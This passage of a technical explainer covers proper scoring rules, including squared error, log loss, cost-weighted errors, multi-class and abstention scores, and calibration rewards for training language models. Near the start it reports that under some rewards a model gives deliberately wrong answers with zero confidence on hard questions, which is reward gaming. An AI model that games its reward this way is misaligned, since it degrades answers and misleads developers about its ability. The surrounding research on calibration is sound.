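| Squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
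| 0.19 times log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With twice the squared error, W(p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = ½, so a model that is less than 50% sure does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With full log loss, this happens below about 65%. The model gave up mostly on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The factor of 0.19 is 1/log 202, so λ = 1 is enough as long as the confidence stays between 1/203 and 202/203.

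Log loss doesn't always cause this collapse. When Damani and colleagues replaced squared error with log loss on HotpotQA, accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.5%, and calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.07. But in an artificial task where the model had to guess the next draw from a five-way lottery, it stopped guessing almost entirely under log loss, whereas it was right 34.4% of the time under squared error.

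An unbounded penalty can also lower accuracy when a model can't improve its score by giving up. Tan and colleagues tried the repaired absolute error from the section on cost ratios, whose penalty for confident wrong answers has no upper limit. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy questions was 33%, compared with 51% for squared error. The two losses gave similar results on their other datasets.

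### Rewards based on users' thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same reward by modelling users who each ignore answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold t. For each user, the reward is 1 for a correct answer the user sees, −1 for a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for an ignored answer. Averaging evenly over all t gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, including the part for correct answers. Weighting by 1/[t(1 − t)], cut off near 0 and 1, gives a reward based on log loss.

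They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year.

| Reward | Calibration error, 2024 | Calibration error, 2025 | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.223 | 0.301 | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Squared error | 0.032 | 0.077 | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Log loss, with cut-offs | 0.075 | 0.084 | 70.1% | 63.8% |

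Both proper rewards did far better than the yes-or-no reward. Squared error gave the lower calibration error, but log loss gave a larger rise in the ratio of correct to wrong answers as users became more cautious. The comparison between squared error and log loss is weak because Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each and tested on a small number of problems.

Wu and colleagues also told the model the user's threshold and let it decide whether to answer. A wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points, or 9 points at t = 0.9, and "I don't know" scored 0. The model hardly responded to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a common training step that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. If a question's sampled answers earn only two different rewards, the division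 erases the size of the penalty.

Without the division, the large penalties at high thresholds made training unstable, so he and his colleagues gradually rescaled all the rewards by 1 − t. By the end of training, a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, matching the weights c and 1 − c in the cost-weighted error. Their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% target.

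### Scoring agents step by step

A language model agent, such as one that uses tools to handle a customer's request, can output its estimated chance of success after every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score each estimate against the final outcome and add up the scores, weighting early steps more heavily. They use this total to evaluate agents, not to train them. The total is strictly proper if the score at each step is, and its weights on cost ratios can be any member of the Beta family. Their examples are log loss, squared error and Beta(2, 4), whose weights peak at c = 0.25.

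The test covered 201 customer-service tasks, and the agent's stated confidence was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling improved the average log loss by 5.67 but changed the AUC by only 0.01. The improvement was so large because log loss has no upper limit when a confident forecast is wrong, whereas squared error could not have changed by more than 1. After the correction, the log loss was only 0.008 better than that of a constant forecast of the success rate, so the stated confidence contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

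## Does the argument hold for more than two classes or actions?

The argument holds for any number of actions, but only partly for more than two classes. Any decision problem, with any number of classes and actions, yields a proper scoring rule. With two classes, every proper scoring rule is also a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions, each described by one cost ratio. This does not hold in general with three or more classes. Squared error can still be interpreted as a set of separate yes-or-no decisions, but users who make other kinds of decision may need a different score.

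### From any decision to a proper scoring rule

Suppose that there are K classes with true probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_K), and that a model gives the forecast q = (q₁, …, q_K). Let C(a, k) be the cost of action a when the true class is k, and let a(q) be the action that would be cheapest on average if q were true. Score the forecast by what a user who trusts it ends up paying:

S(q, k) = C(a(q), k).

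This rule is proper, and the proof takes three lines:

1. A user who acts on q takes the action a(q), and pays p₁C(a(q), 1) + … + p_K·C(a(q), K) on average.
2. Under the true probabilities p, no action has a lower average cost than a(p), because that is how a(p) was chosen.
3. So acting on q costs at least as much on average as acting on p, which means that L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q).

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, credit the general construction to Grünwald and Dawid and use it to repair improper scores. They treat the reported forecast as the action, and score the report that would be best if the forecast were true. Under absolute error with two classes, the best report is 0 or 1, so the repaired score is the error rate. The repair fails when there is no best report. For example, if forecasters report a mean and a variance and are scored by the squared error divided by the variance,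 they can always lower their expected score by reporting a larger variance.

For example, adding a third action, referring a payment to a human reviewer, replaces the single threshold with two. If a review costs the bank $5, the reviewer is always right, a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $180, the thresholds are 1/36, or 2.8%, and 75%.

| Forecast | Action | Cost if legitimate | Cost if fraudulent |
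|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.8% | Approve | $0 | $180 |
| 2.8% to 75% | Refer to a human | $5 | $5 |
| Above 75% | Block | $20 | $0 |

The last two columns form a proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 10% and 60% lead to the same action and get the same score.

This score is also a weighted sum of two cost-weighted errors, 180 times the error at c = 1/36 plus 20 times the error at c = 3/4. For a legitimate payment with a forecast of 90%, for example, the sum is 180 × 1/36 + 20 × 3/4 = $20. The two-class theorem therefore covers the bank whether it has two actions or three. A fourth action would add at most one more threshold.

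### The shape behind every proper scoring rule

Leonard Savage's form of the theorem, which an earlier section gave for two classes, extends to any number of classes. H(p) denotes the expected loss of an honest forecast. For the bank with three actions, H(p) is the lowest of 180p, 5 and 20(1 − p), so its graph rises in a straight line, stays level at 5, and then falls in a straight line.

For any fixed forecast, the expected loss is a straight line in p (or a plane, with three classes). H is the lowest of these lines or planes at each p, so it can never bend upwards.

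With three classes, the possible probabilities form a triangle with one corner for each class, and H is a dome above it. Lay a flat board on the dome so that it touches at the forecast q. The loss when class k happens is the height of the board above corner k. In symbols, with H_j for the derivative of H with respect to the probability of class j,

S(q, k) = H(q) + H_k(q) − [q₁H₁(q) + … + q_K·H_K(q)].

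If the true probabilities are p, the expected loss of the forecast q is the height of the board above the point p. The board is never below the dome, so the expected loss is at least H(p), and a forecast of p achieves this minimum. If the dome has no flat parts, only that forecast achieves it, so the rule is strictly proper.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that every proper scoring rule arises in this way, provided that it gives an infinite loss only when something happens that the forecast had ruled out. (They work with rewards instead of losses, so their dome is upside down and H becomes a convex function.)

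| Score | Expected loss of an honest forecast, H(p) | Loss when class k happens |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) | 1 − 2q_k + (q₁² + … + q_K²) |
| Log loss | −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) | −log q_k |
| Error rate | 1 − the largest p_j | 0 if the top class is right, 1 if not |

The squared error here is summed over all the classes, as in Brier's original version.

A rule is not necessarily proper just because the expected loss of an honest forecast is a concave function of the true probabilities. The losses for each forecast must also lie on a flat surface that touches the graph of that function at the forecast and never passes below it. Absolute error fails this second condition even with two classes, where the surface is a straight line. If p is the true probability of one class, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 2p(1 − p), the same as its expected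 squared error summed over both classes. But a forecast of 0.3 has absolute losses of 0.3 and 0.7, and the line between them passes below the curve 2p(1 − p) at p = 0.4. When the true probability is 0.4, a forecast of 0.3 therefore has an expected absolute error of 0.46, which is lower than the 0.48 for a forecast of 0.4.

### Why one cost ratio is no longer enough

With two classes, the dome for a single cost-weighted error is a tent with its peak at c. A dome made of straight lines is a weighted sum of tents, one for each crease, which is why the bank's three-action score splits into two parts. The weight function w(c) only has to give the weight on each tent.

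With three classes, the creases are lines across the triangle, and they can meet. Where exactly three meet, the sharpness of one determines the sharpness of the other two, because otherwise the flat pieces wouldn't fit together. If all the creases connect through such points, only the roof's overall height can vary, so the roof cannot be a sum of simpler ones.

In the simplest case, a user must name one of three diseases, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. The graph of the lowest expected loss against the disease probabilities is a pyramid with three faces, whose three creases meet where the diseases are equally likely. Although this score is just the error rate, no weighted combination of scores for yes-or-no decisions produces it.

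Decisions with more actions have more complicated graphs of lowest expected loss against the forecast, and there is no limit to the shapes that can't be split into a weighted average of others. Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016), in *Composite Multiclass Losses*, proved that any proper loss with three or more classes, including squared error, can be approximated as closely as one likes, at almost every forecast, by losses that can't be split. Every proper loss is still an average of unsplittable ones, but there are too many of these to give a short list of basic decisions to put weights on.

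This matters for the guarantees for all users discussed earlier, because the two-class versions rely on checking one threshold at a time. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* notes that Kleinberg and colleagues showed that no finite-dimensional family can take the place of these thresholds when there are more classes. Whether efficient algorithms exist for that case is an open question.

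Developers can still design a loss for their own users. Williamson and colleagues describe one method, which starts with a proper two-class loss for each pair of classes. If the true class is i, the method takes the loss for i paired with each other class j, evaluated at the forecast q_i/(q_i + q_j), and adds these up to get a total loss that is also proper. A skin clinic could put the weight on low thresholds in the loss for melanoma against a harmless mole, and treat both mistakes alike in the loss for a mole against a wart.

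### What multi-class squared error averages over

Most proper losses can't be described simply in terms of cost ratios, but the two most common ones can. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* considers users who decide separately for each class whether to flag a case as belonging to it. A doctor with seven possible diagnoses makes seven such decisions, each with a cost ratio c.

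If every c is equally likely for every class, the average cost of each class's flag is half the squared error of that class's probability. The average costs of all the flags therefore add up to half the multi-class squared error. For example, if the forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the first class is the true one, the average costs are 0.125, 0.045 and 0.02, which add up to 0.19, half the squared error of 0.38.

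Weighting the same decisions by 1/c gives log loss. The loss for each class is q_j if the class is wrong and −log q_j − (1 − q_j) if it is right. This is the loss derived in an earlier section for a bank whose false alarms always cost $20. Adding these losses over the classes leaves −log q_k, because the probabilities sum to one.

The paper calls the implied distributions of users "pathological" for both losses, as it does with two classes.

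The user also makes a separate decision about whether to flag each class. With a forecast of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), a user with c = 0.3 flags the first two classes, and one with c = 0.5 flags none. Separate decisions suit treatments that a doctor can combine, but not a choice between two operations.

### Scores for testing one possibility at a time

Doctors and engineers often check possible causes one after another and stop when they find the right one. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, build a score from this kind of search. (The name refers to the "Pandora problem" that the economist Martin Weitzman studied in 1979.)

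Suppose that testing for class j costs t_j and always gives the right answer. Testing j before k costs t_j + (1 − q_j)t_k on average, and the other order costs t_k + (1 − q_k)t_j. Testing j first is at least as cheap when

q_j/t_j ≥ q_k/t_k.

The best plan is therefore to test in order of probability divided by cost. The developer doesn't know the costs, so the score averages over them, with each test's cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the true class is i, the expected amount wasted on testing another class j depends only on the ratio r = q_i/q_j:

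wasted cost = (3 − 2r)/6 if r ≤ 1, and 1/(6r²) if r > 1.

Pandora's Regret is the sum of these amounts over all the wrong classes, multiplied by 2/(K − 1). It is strictly proper, because a forecast with the wrong odds between two classes leads to the wrong order at some test costs.

The score depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, which log loss ignores. Suppose the first of three classes is true and each test costs up to $100. A forecast of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) wastes $18.75 on average, and (0.4, 0.6, 0) wastes $27.78, because the user will usually test the second class first. Both forecasts have a log loss of 0.92, but their squared errors are 0.54 and 0.72. Flores and colleagues show that log loss does measure the cost of a search if everyone tests the classes in a fixed order, whatever the tests cost.

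They tested the score on 597 image classifiers. For each one, they simulated the cost of diagnosing skin lesions (seven classes) and retinal conditions (four classes), using US prices such as $383.77 for a suspected melanoma and $75.15 for a harmless lesion. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the classifiers agreed with the ranking by cost, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Forecasts | Images | Pandora's Regret | Log loss | Accuracy |
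|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | Skin | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| As trained | Retina | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Wrong classes' probabilities distorted | Skin | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Wrong classes' probabilities distorted | Retina | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

With ordinary forecasts, the score has a small advantage over log loss. The advantage is large only on the skin images, after Flores and colleagues deliberately distorted the part of the forecast that log loss ignores. The simulated costs also come from the same model of search as the score, which favours the score, and the comparison doesn't include squared error. If one test can rule out several diseases at once, the simple sum over pairs may no longer apply.

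### Scores for systems that may abstain

Many systems give an answer with a confidence, and the user either accepts the answer or rejects it and, for example, asks a person. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of scores from this decision. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right answer costs nothing and rejecting an answer costs γ. Accepting an answer with confidence s costs 1 − s on average, so the user should accept when 1 − s ≤ γ. The three-line proof shows that scoring the system by the resulting cost is proper.

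The rejection cost is usually unknown, so they average over γ with weights proportional to γ^(n−1), where the developer chooses n. For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is very large, the scores are:

| Confidence and result | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, right | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60%, right | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 60%, wrong | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
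| 90%, wrong | 2.40 | 1.81 | 1.49 |

With n = 1, every γ has equal weight, and the score is 1 minus the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train language models, which combined correctness with squared error. With n = 0, the penalty for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit. Estienne and colleagues recommend this version for cases where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, the score approaches a simple count of errors.

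The usual measure for such systems is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarizes how the error rate changes as users accept more answers. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it. But a user who compares the confidence with γ would then reject many answers worth accepting.

The right measure of uncertainty depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Some systems report entropy, the H(p) of log loss, instead of confidence in the top answer. A forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.69, and one of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.23. A user who rejects high-entropy answers would reject the second forecast before the first, although the second forecast's top answer is more likely to be right.

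### When a wrong call scores better than a right one

With more than two classes, squared error can give a better score to a forecast whose top class is wrong than to one whose top class is right. If class 1 is true, the forecast (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has the right top class and scores 0.653. If class 2 is true, (0.51, 0.49, 0) has the wrong top class but gets a better score, 0.520. Log loss also favors the second forecast, at 0.71 against 1.08. This can't happen with two classes, because the true class has a probability of at least one half when the top class is right and at most one half when it is wrong.

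*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) treats this as a defect and adds a penalty to every wrong call. For squared error the penalty is (K − 1)/K, the highest score a right call can get. With three classes the penalty is 0.667, which raises the wrong call's score from 0.520 to 1.187.

A smaller penalty is enough to put every right call ahead of every wrong one. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, points out that a wrong call never scores below ½, the score when the true class and one other each get 50%, so any penalty above (K − 1)/K − ½ works. With three classes this threshold is 0.167, a quarter of the published penalty. The published code makes the penalty even larger relative to the squared error, because it divides the squared error, but not the penalty, by the number of classes.

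The penalised score remains strictly proper only if the rule for ties picks a single class. The error rate is then proper, and adding a multiple of it to a strictly proper rule gives another strictly proper rule. The published code instead counts a tie as correct whenever the true class is among the tied ones, so a forecast of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is never penalised. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected score with the published penalty is 0.953 for the honest forecast and 0.667 for the three-way tie, where lower is better.

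The argument for leaving squared error unchanged is that a forecast that barely favours the correct class gives little information. Suppose the forecast is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) in a case where the first class is true, and (0.51, 0.49, 0) in a case where the second is true. The first forecast favours the correct class but is almost uniform. The second favours the wrong class, but it correctly rules out the third and gives the true one nearly half the probability. A user who tests one class at a time, with each test costing up to $100, wastes $31 on average with the first forecast and $18 with the second. If both forecasts are calibrated, the favoured class is correct 34% of the time for forecasts like the first and 51% of the time for forecasts like the second, so the first was lucky to do better here.

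The penalty also makes the score jump. If class 1 is true and the forecast changes from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), squared error rises by 0.02, but the score with the published penalty rises by 0.69.

The complaint is fair for users who must name one class and gain nothing from a near miss, so that their score is the error rate. Adding a penalty to squared error mixes these users with those who flag each class separately, so the size of the penalty should reflect how many users take the top class. Wanting every correct prediction to score better than every wrong one doesn't justify any particular size.

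Ahmadian also tested whether larger penalties help developers choose between versions of a model saved during training. On ten-class problems, the chosen models' F1 score, averaged over classes, rose with the penalty, but only within the noise. A problem with 47 classes showed no such pattern.
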